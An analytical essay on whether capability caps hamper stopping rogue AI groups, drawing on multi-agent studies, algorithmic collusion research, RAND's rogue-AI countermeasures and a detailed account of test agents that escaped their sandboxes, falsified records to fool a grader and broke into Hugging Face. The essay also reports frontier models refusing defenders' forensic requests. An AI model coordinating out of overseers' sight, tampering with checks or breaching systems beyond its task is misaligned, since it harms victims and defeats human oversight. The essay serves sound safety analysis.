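Unlike the sepsis teams, which shared an employer, the agents studied in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) act for different people while drawing on the same resource. The paper compares teams of these agents with a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user, in 77 scenarios. The table gives results for two Claude models in three of the four settings, as a share of the best possible outcome.

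| Shared resource | Opus 5: one coordinator | Opus 5: team with messages | Sonnet 5: one coordinator | Sonnet 5: team with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Fully booked clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The fourth setting involved group food orders and bookings in which one user had made a particular request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

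Larger teams were often less active. When teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and runs in which they did this usually scored higher. A thousand agents that meet by chance and have different goals may therefore be much less than a thousand times as dangerous as one.

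That is only mildly reassuring, because the weakness is easy to fix. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent to the computing teams and told it to rank jobs by value. Teams serving four or eight users then did better than the single coordinator, but the largest teams did not. A rogue group might likewise need only one competent organiser. Some groups also have no conflicting aims. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, shared the goal of solving a security task.

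### Coordination without messages

All the teams so far were made of general agents, and most of them could communicate, but the trading and freight systems in the grain scenario are narrow and cannot exchange messages. The best evidence about systems like these comes from economics.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market. In their basic experiment, two firms repeatedly set prices at the same time. If each firm considered only the current round, competition would hold prices down, because the firm that charged less would win customers from the other.

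The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a score Q(s, a) for charging price a in situation s, where the situation is the set of recent prices. After every round it updates one score:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the program has just made, and max Q(s′, a′) is the best score available in the new situation, s′. The learning rate α sets how far the latest result changes the old score, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The program usually charges the price with the highest score, but it sometimes picks a price at random to learn more.

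Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions, and in each session the same programs played until their behaviour settled. They typically ended up charging a little less than a monopolist would and much more than competing firms would. Nobody had told them to collude, they could not communicate, and they began with no knowledge of the market. If one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price, which made undercutting unprofitable. The effect weakened as the number of firms increased but was still substantial with three or four.

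Learning to collude took hundreds of thousands of rounds. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) uses a figure of one million rounds, or about 114 years in a market where prices change once an hour. It also shows that more advanced algorithms can learn to collude much faster, though only in some runs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes experiments in which collusion disappeared when the programs explored enough, or broke down when they moved from training to a real market.

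Language models do not need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put them in a similar market and told each in plain language to maximise its firm's long-term profit. The agents could not exchange messages, and their instructions did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a machine. They quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. An August 2026 version of the paper found the same with GPT-5.2. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market among themselves.

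To find out why this happens, Fish and colleagues inserted a passage about avoiding price wars into an agent's reasoning, and the agent charged substantially more. So fear of a price war, or at least text expressing that fear, was part of the cause. Small changes to the instructions also affected the results. Repeating that the agent should focus on long-term profit, which a regulator could hardly ban a firm from telling its software, brought profits close to a monopolist's. Adding that lower prices could increase sales led to lower prices, though they were still above the competitive level.

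*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites some evidence from real markets, a study of German petrol stations with a single local rival. Margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. The two systems together did what neither could do alone, so premise 2 can be true even of narrow systems that never communicate. But keeping petrol expensive is very different from resisting a shutdown, and either station could easily have switched its software off.

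### Collusion, habit and accident

Coordination can be deliberate, learned or accidental, and this affects how hard it is to stop.

Deliberate collusion involves a plan. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives the example of *Topkins*, an American case in which people who sold posters on Amazon agreed on prices and wrote code to carry out the agreement. AI agents that worked out a joint plan in messages would also be colluding deliberately, even if no person had asked them to. Such a plan leaves evidence, but the agents might take steps to protect the plan.

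In learned tacit coordination, systems coordinate without an agreement, as did the pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues and the language models that Fish and colleagues tested. Such coordination is generally lawful in the United States, according to *Learning to Charge More*, because antitrust liability depends on an agreement. An investigator can still detect some of it by making one program cut its price and seeing whether the others punish the cut.

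That test can miss accidents, in which systems harm people through an interaction that none of them aims at. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes programs that can reach high prices even though they store too little about the past to threaten anyone. Calvano and colleagues mention another route, which they call "collusion by mistake". Suppose two hotels raise their prices at the same time. Neither loses many guests, because the other has become expensive too. If each hotel's software ignores the competitor, it will estimate that guests do not mind paying more and keep the price high.

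The feedback between freight and trading in the grain scenario is an accident of this kind. To stop it, someone has to notice the loop and break it at one point, for instance by restoring the rule that a person must approve large orders. Neither system has a plan to defend, so this should not take a stronger AI. The coding agent is a harder case. Its job is to keep the service running, so it resists a shutdown by restarting the service, without colluding with anyone. The objection to caps depends on systems resisting attempts to stop them, and experiments on prices provide very little evidence of that.

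### What holds a group back

Messages do not always arrive in time to be useful. When Paliskara and colleagues had agents arrange group orders, the user's special request was sent to the agent placing the order in at least 94 per cent of completed runs, but that agent could see it when placing the order in only 47 to 67 per cent. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could not message one another succeeded 81.0 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for those that could. The agents without messaging still had access to shared patient notes, which seem to have been enough.

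A group made up of copies of one model has a different weakness. Tomašev and colleagues note that copies may be less likely to work at cross purposes, which would make them easier to organise. But copies may also make the same mistakes. Suppose that three agents each get a question wrong 10 per cent of the time and decide by majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, the group is wrong with probability

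3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8 per cent. If all three fail on the same questions, the group is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the two additional agents have added nothing but cost. Real copies probably fall somewhere between. Paliskara and colleagues cite research which found that a single agent often does as well as a team built from copies of one model. Shared mistakes could help a rescuer, since a trick that stops one copy may well stop them all.

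Groups also depend on infrastructure. The nine agents in the sepsis experiment worked in one shared folder, so anyone who could lock that folder could have stopped the whole team. Larger groups need chips, electricity, usually a cloud provider, and working protocols for exchanging messages. Pricing programs need less because they coordinate through prices that everyone can see, and nobody can cut that link without interfering with the market itself.

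### More agents under the same cap

The capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Li's November 2026 estimate for Epoch AI, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The figures differ because agents also need memory and communication between chips, which the index behind the higher estimate accounts for (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*).

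*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run at once on the AI chips made from 2025 to 2027. It uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, to calculate how many chips manufacturers could make, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run. The estimate is tens to hundreds of millions of agents if all of them use today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion if they use DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run.

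A cap on training does not slow this growth, because it does not limit the number of copies. New chips and better software for running models therefore increase the number of legal agents every year, even if none of them becomes more capable.

A rogue group would not have access to all of this capacity. In *Is a compute crunch coming*, published in May 2026, Epoch AI forecast that if trends continued, computing power would soon become scarce, particularly for the long tasks that agents perform, and access to the best models would become more expensive. Rogue agents would have to outbid paying customers for computing power or steal it.

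## What happened when 1,200 AI agents coordinated in July 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It meant the agents to work alone, but 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to do either. OpenAI was already paying for their computing power, so they did not have to look for any.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. Three outside researchers published their own account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI going through the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

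### How the agents found one another

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. It switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

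Some of the tasks were impossible, because the specified flaw could not lead to the flag. 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI found that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An agent that does not give up on an impossible task starts looking for other ways to pass. All the sandboxes could install software from one shared internal service. Agents noticed traces of other agents there and worked out that they could leave messages.

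On 12 May an agent in training had already left a note on the service asking others for a missing file. Later that month a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On-call staff traced a 27 June security alert to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' traffic crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which unintentionally wiped the message board. It then restarted the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not realise how significant the board was.

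Agents began leaving messages again on 8 July. The main board opened late that evening, when an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On finding the board, one agent wrote in its recorded reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

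### An organiser nobody appointed

On the morning of 9 July an agent with a much larger computing budget joined the board. It had the same task as the board's founder, which gave it its notes. The newcomer then sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the newcomer. The agents on the board produced their own lead agent, whereas Paliskara and colleagues had to add one to their teams.

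The agents also developed rules under which an agent could ask the others to hold off or could veto a plan. By 13 July, some agents were signing their messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. The rules worked unevenly. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about forty seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none did.

Some agents risked their own tasks to gather information for the rest. A run ends when the agent submits its answer, so no agent can watch its own work being graded, but it can help others learn something about the process. Organisers looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer for experiments that might ruin their runs. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. This is some of the best evidence for premise 2 outside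 a planned experiment. They also say that the group had not found a general way to fool the grader by 13 July, and that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### What they were trying to find out

Within hours of opening the board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected a grader to review the records of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They therefore spent much of their effort trying to fool this grader, including by tampering with the records. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain actions that agents falsified. As far as the investigators could see, these were all small tests.

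OpenAI's grader did not check how an agent had found the flag, so any of the agents could have submitted it on the first night and received full marks. Instead, they attacked another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents turned to Hugging Face hoping to find records of earlier ExploitGym runs that might reveal how the grader worked. OpenAI (2026) had given a simpler explanation in its first statement, on 21 July, that the models wanted to steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The grader was the main motive for about 60 and the solutions for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications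 closely, and the two motives overlap, since a record of someone else's run could help with both.

The same analysis found that 66 of the 100 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly. The goal was only to pass a test, but access to other people's computers is useful for almost any goal.

Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One agent suggested to the others that they send the owner of a private dataset a polite email asking for access. The agent that had found the first way into Hugging Face's servers vetoed the email on the grounds that it would be manipulating a real person. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

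### The attack

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent extracted private data from a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of agents dropped their other projects, and by about 16:00 UTC they were running their own commands on the company's machines. Of 533 agents already on the board before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

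By OpenAI's account, the agents went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They read some private data, including solutions to the test, and copied internal source code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they altered public models or datasets.

### Who stopped the agents

| When (UTC) | What stopped | Who or what stopped it |
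|---|---|---|
| 5 July | The shared software service and, incidentally, the first message board | OpenAI staff |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack | Unknown |
| 13 July, by 14:14 | The remaining agents' access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face staff |
| 19 July, from 17:37 | ExploitGym runs in progress | OpenAI staff |
| 20 July | All new ExploitGym runs | OpenAI staff |
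| 23–25 July | The internal research model, including its training | OpenAI staff |

The largest single drop in the number of attackers came at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis had identified as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. They think an outside process probably killed the runs before their budgets ran out, because the agents had started at different times and had not mentioned a shared deadline. OpenAI's chronology lists no action by its staff at that hour. The stop is very unlikely to have been a response to the attack, because OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, and Hugging Face had no control over OpenAI's machines.

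The attack slowed but did not end. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the victim's later report, gives 7,677 recorded actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. The remaining agents went on to copy source code, and by 13 July another agent had become an important coordinator on the board. Removing such a group's organisers evidently weakens it, but the other agents can carry on with what the organisers have already shared.

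Hugging Face removed the remaining agents on Monday 13 July. It revoked the stolen credentials, cut off the agents' network access and had the cloud company Modal block them from a customer's machine they had been using as a base. Some agents mistook the lockout for a technical fault and decided to wait for the service to recover.

If the runs had not ended on 12 July, Hugging Face would have faced the full group for another day and a half. Its defences produced warnings during the weekend, according to noze, but nobody raised their priority or connected them in time. Hugging Face says an AI-assisted system eventually linked the warnings and revealed the break-in. It has since set up serious alerts to page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

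Hugging Face could block access to its own systems, but it could not shut down the agents because it did not know whose they were. It disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any of OpenAI's data was affected.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had returned to OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July at 12:03, a monitoring tool reported unusual activity on the company's research systems. In the roughly five and a half hours before staff began stopping the runs, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model. They had used material that earlier agents left on the shared service to regain administrator access, so stopping the earlier agents had not removed what they had learned.

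The companies discovered the connection by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI then blocked the test entirely. It shut down the research model's workloads by 23 July and its training by 25 July, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version from the same model family.

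OpenAI had the authority, the access to the machines and the capability to stop its agents, but it only partly detected what they were doing. Its staff saw a message board in May and received an alert in June, but did not recognise what they were looking at. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors with this incident in mind. Under its new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

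### The defenders' models refuse

After the attack, Hugging Face had to work out from more than 17,000 recorded actions what the agents had taken and which of their traces were decoys. It first sent the records to commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The later report named the models as Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze.

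Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company. The analysis took hours instead of the days that Hugging Face says such work usually takes.

Wijk and colleagues had the same problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters interfered with the work until the company gave them a version without the filters, which they describe as crucial to their work.

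The incident shows that refusing to help defenders can do harm, which supports critics of restrictions on strong AI, but it is much weaker evidence of what defenders would lose under a cap. When Hugging Face was under attack, it asked the best models for help and they refused, while the attacking agents ran with their safeguards reduced. These restrictions limited who could use a strong model and for what, so the model's owner could lift them. OpenAI did so for the investigators, and after the attack it admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access. Under a cap, nobody could unlock a stronger model in an emergency if none had been trained. Hugging Face writes that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advises companies to choose and vet a model that they can run themselves before they need it. After the attack, the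 Cloud Security Alliance similarly advised security chiefs to obtain both commercial and open-weight models that are good at cybersecurity.

Supporters of caps can be encouraged that GLM 5.2, a model anyone can download, was good enough to explain what the agents had done, even though it was almost certainly weaker than the research model behind most of the attack. But its task was easier than that of the agents, which had to find their way into systems they had never seen. Hugging Face ended the intrusion by revoking credentials and cutting connections, which depended more on controlling the systems than on having a capable model.

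According to SANS's *SEC536*, a course on testing the security of AI systems, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies during the clean-up, because its staff could not tell scattered pieces of test code from real malware. A stronger model might have told them apart and spared the staff some of that work. A hospital or a power company might find it much harder than Hugging Face did to take a third of its systems out of service.

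GLM 5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because nobody could stop the company from using it, and an attacker would have the same freedom. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it still did not know whether the agents ran on a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one.

### How much one incident can prove

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on two general-purpose models whose power was not capped. The 2025 draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP would almost certainly have ruled out both, so a supporter of caps can argue that a cap would have prevented the attack. That argument gets weaker as other models catch up. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to reach comparable ability soon, and a cap adopted after their release could not recall the open ones.

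The agents were also unusually easy to switch off once OpenAI understood what was happening. They used other people's services to store files, relay traffic and run commands, but their models ran on OpenAI's own machines. If they had been copies of an open model on rented servers in a dozen countries, no single company could have stopped them all.

The agents' common origin probably also helped them cooperate. They often seemed to understand messages that gave very little context, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the same or similar models were working on similar tasks. OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents in some settings. Trading and freight systems from different companies would have neither advantage.

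This was also a weak test of how hard agents would fight a shutdown. The agents often planned ways around automated security checks that blocked them, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. Many of their tricks were meant to deceive a grader that did not exist. A group that expected people to shut it down and tried to prevent it could be far harder to stop.

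Wijk and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their investigation. They studied mainly the week from 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the later break-in at OpenAI. They could not question the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the attackers. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They say it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, and they cannot rule out that it lied.

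OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report. It did not pay them, but it gave them computing credits, and they used about $400,000 worth. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

Hugging Face recorded the break-in on its own systems before it knew who was responsible, so the evidence for the attack and its scale does not depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement. The agents' motives are much less certain, as is the claim that they achieved together what none could have achieved alone.

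## Does stopping rogue systems take a more powerful AI?

Premise 3 is that stopping a rogue group takes more capability than the group has. The July attack gives it little support, because staff at two companies stopped the agents without a stronger AI. But OpenAI owned the machines its agents ran on. The premise is more plausible for a group that has spread to computers all over the world, because no single defender controls the hardware.

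*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, assesses three ways to fight an AI like that. It deals with an extreme case in which the AI has spread around the world or soon will, can keep itself running without human maintainers, and is an imminent threat to human welfare and to the survival of the US government. Vermeer looked only at measures that have global reach and that the United States could take alone at short notice, which excludes local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

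### Nuclear weapons in space

The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that induces high voltages in wires. The pulse peaks at 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire and could destroy small components attached to it.

Each warhead covers less ground than one might expect. By Vermeer's estimate, the pulse exceeds three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The contiguous United States has an area of roughly 8 million square kilometres, so covering it would take about

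8,000,000 / 100,000 = 80 detonations,

and he gives a range of 50 to 100. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would also have to be staggered, because the atmosphere needs an unknown length of time to recover after each one.

The plan works only if four things are true:

- The pulse damages enough of the hardware the AI depends on. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, and data centres may be built in much the same way. Nobody can find out how much would survive without setting off a real pulse.
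- The United States has enough suitable warheads, and the means to deliver them.
- The pulse does more harm to the AI than to the people fighting it, who also need electricity, telephones and computers.
- Other nuclear powers do not retaliate. From the ground, the operation would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war.

Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially on a global scale. If the authorities know which data centres to hit, they have less destructive ways to stop them.

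### Switching off the internet

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to copy itself and for the copies to coordinate. Vermeer considers three methods, which governments could combine.

One method is to disrupt internet routing. The internet consists of many separate networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. If the companies that run the global backbone all withdrew their announcements at once, almost the entire internet would become unreachable. The US government would need control of nearly all of those companies simultaneously, but most are probably foreign and nobody publishes a full list of them. The shutdown would also have to take effect before automatic monitoring reversed it. Finally, the AI would have to be unable to build fast routes of its own through smaller networks, which Vermeer doubts would be true of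 a highly capable AI.

Another method is to attack the domain name system, which translates readable addresses into the numbers computers use. Twelve organisations run the thirteen root servers at the top of this system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer thinks this is more feasible than attacking routing, but the US government would still have to take over all twelve operators at once. Many other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. The attack would also work only against an AI that relied on domain names. Vermeer calls the system "a solution to a human problem", and an AI could store the numbers instead.

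The last method is to disconnect the hardware. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and over 600 undersea cables, including planned ones. Disabling the largest ten to twenty exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic. The rest could still travel by satellite or over big content companies' private links. A fuller disconnection would require thousands of people to pull out cables at hundreds of sites, and nearly all governments to agree to it. Vermeer judges this infeasible unless engineers first rebuild the internet to allow it.

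Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise that work without the internet. Hospitals, banks and traffic systems would be offline too.

These verdicts depend partly on how clever the AI is. Any competent agent can keep a list of numeric addresses, so a cap would not make the attack on domain names much more effective. Building a new worldwide routing system out of small networks is far harder, and a group of capped agents might well fail at it. A cap would help the people trying to stop the group there, even though they had no stronger AI.

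### Setting AI against AI

Vermeer's remaining option is to fight the rogue AI with AI tools, which would be narrow models with little or no freedom to act on their own. He describes two kinds.

Digital vermin would copy themselves onto any computer the rogue AI might use and waste its processing time on pointless calculations, which would also take that time from the computer's owner. They would need to break into new machines and modify themselves fast enough to survive the rogue AI's attempts to delete them. Ideally they would also contain a kill switch so people could get rid of them afterwards, but Vermeer treats this as optional because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. He also thinks a sufficiently capable AI might wipe out the vermin anyway.

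A hunter/killer AI would search for copies of the rogue AI and remove them. Vermeer says it must be able to break into new machines, stay there, and beat an opponent that adapts and has a lot of computing power. It must also stay under human control, or at least reliably share human aims.

He assumes the hacking ability would exist by then, since the rogue AI would already have it. But the other two requirements may be incompatible. The rogue AI acts without waiting for anyone's approval, and a hunter that has to wait may be too slow to beat it.

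If a person must approve each deletion and each check takes a minute, one reviewer working nonstop would need about seven days to remove 10,000 copies. A hundred reviewers could finish in under two hours, unless the copies multiplied faster than they could be reviewed. Without human approval, the hunter is a self-spreading program that deletes software from other people's computers, and sooner or later it will delete something that a hospital needs. Vermeer considers having other AIs supervise the hunter, but he warns that they might restrict it too much for it to stop the rogue system.

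The hunter would have a major advantage in computing power. Its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to take what it could from scattered devices and fight their defences. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restraints on the hunter, provided that more computing power produces more capability.

A cap on training would not worsen the dilemma, because the dilemma is about how much freedom to give the hunter, not how strong it is. Both sides could run copies of the same permitted model, but then the hunters might share whatever flaw made the first copies go rogue. In July, nearly all the agents already on the message board joined the attack. A cautious government would build its hunters from a different model.

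Vermeer finds AI tools more promising than nuclear pulses or an internet shutdown, but highly speculative. He suggests that governments might use hunters first, then shut down the internet to stop the surviving copies from spreading, and use nuclear weapons only if all else failed. This order makes sense because hunters could not travel far after a shutdown.

He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments need to plan together before a crisis, and that prevention is therefore essential. This supports premise 3 less than it first appears to. Two of his three options do not use AI, and they fail mainly because of foreign control, spare connections and collateral damage. A stronger AI might help the US government hack a foreign network company, but it could not reassure Russia about 150 nuclear explosions. His rules also exclude the kind of cooperation he ends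 up recommending. The AI he has in mind is also far more dangerous than the one that attacked Hugging Face, let alone the freight and trading systems in the grain scenario.

### A model of many against many

The following example uses invented figures to illustrate whether computing power can substitute for a stronger AI.

Every system has the same capability, c, which is the most the cap allows. Groups get stronger as they grow, but they lose some of the gain to coordination. A simple way to represent this is to say that a group of n systems has strength

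c × √n.

Four systems are then worth two working separately without any loss, and 10,000 are worth 100. Suppose the world has a million systems and 10,000 of them go rogue. The defenders have the other 99 per cent, so their strength is

c × √990,000 ≈ 995c,

while the rogue group's is

c × √10,000 = 100c.

The defenders are about ten times as strong. This ratio is the same whether the cap is high or low, because the capability c appears on both sides and cancels out. A cap on individual systems therefore does not by itself favour the rogue group.

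In the model, premise 3 can also be true without supporting the objection to caps. Suppose that stopping a group takes five times its strength, because the defenders must find every copy and avoid breaking anything. The defenders then need 500c, which is more capability than the group has, but they have 995c. They get it by running more systems, none of which is stronger than any rogue one.

The defenders' advantage depends on how well groups combine. If coordination cost nothing, they would be 99 times as strong as the rogue group. If strength grew only with the fourth root of a group's size, they would be about three times as strong. If extra systems added nothing, the advantage would vanish, but a rogue group would then be no stronger than a single agent, and premise 2 would be false. (On some tasks teams do worse than one agent, as Kim and colleagues found, and a formula this simple leaves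 that out.)

The table gives the original case and three in which the defenders lose.

| Case | Defending systems | Rogue systems | Defenders' strength | Rogue strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders act together at once | 990,000 | 10,000 | 995c | 100c |
| Defenders form 100 separate groups | 9,900 in each | 10,000 | 99.5c each | 100c |
| Defenders wait six days | 360,000 | 640,000 | 600c | 800c |
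| Only the law-abiding obey a limit on total numbers | 2,500 | 10,000 | 50c | 100c |

In the divided case, the rogue group attacks the hundred defending groups one at a time, and none of them helps another. Each is very slightly weaker than the attacker. Together the defenders still own 99 per cent of the world's systems, but the group under attack can use only its own.

The same figures apply if the defenders are united but can spare only one system in a hundred. This is quite realistic, because most AI systems will be busy with freight, accounts or customer service, and their owners will want to keep them there. Owning 99 per cent of the computing power helps in an emergency only if someone can redirect it.

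In the slow case, the rogue group doubles every day by taking over other people's systems. After five days it has 320,000 systems, still less than a third of the total. After six it has 640,000 and is stronger than everyone else combined. The dispute procedure in the 2025 draft agreement gives a government five days to answer a complaint.

The last case is a cap on the total number of systems running. Suppose a treaty rations inference so that everyone together may run only 2,500 systems, and the remaining chips sit idle. A rogue group steals some of the idle chips and runs 10,000. The defenders now have half its strength, only because they obeyed the treaty. A government could avoid this by writing an emergency exception into the ration or by locking the idle chips so that nobody could steal them. Limits on chip production don't have this flaw, because they don't create a stock of idle chips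 to steal.

Aguirre's speed limit on connected systems is the closest real example of a cap that would handicap rescuers, since rescuers who pooled their agents would have to obey it and a rogue group would not. But the limit is so high that it would put rescuers at a disadvantage only against a very large rogue group.

A different problem arises if someone has secretly trained a system above the cap. If each rogue system were ten times as capable as a legal one, the rogue group's strength would rise to 1,000c, and the defenders would lose their advantage. That would be a failure to enforce the cap, whereas the objection to caps assumes that everyone complies.

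### A hardened network falls

The capability c cancels out only because the groups in the model oppose each other. It does not cancel when a group has to get past a fixed obstacle, such as a well-secured network. The outcome then depends on whether the attacker is capable enough, and the best recent evidence on this comes from two British government bodies.

The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) on attempts by three OpenAI models to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help. An AI had first beaten one of the institute's earlier tests, a small and weakly defended network, only in April. Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months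 on it with the security firm SpecterOps, followed many of the best practices of cyber defence, and had the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) review the design. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberate weak path for the models to find.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
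| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier networks.

The conditions favored the attackers. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start. An alert team might have noticed the intruder during those 15 hours. But Hugging Face's staff missed warnings during the July attack, so having no defenders was not very unrealistic.

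The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is more useful for judging caps. Sol, which had powered some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, never broke into Zero Energy. If Sol had been the strongest model anyone could run, the network would have survived every attack in this test. This is a good argument for capping single systems, because a low enough cap keeps every attacker too weak to break a well-built defence, and the defender needs no AI to benefit. But large teams of Sol agents might still have found a way in, and a fixed limit on training would allow more capable models over time.

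Critics of caps can cite the same result. Stopping a rogue agent may require breaking into the machine it runs on if the machine's owner will not cooperate or cannot be identified. GPT-6.2 Astra would be very good at this, but a cap that banned everyone from using it would also keep it from the people trying to stop the agent.

### Attacks in the real world

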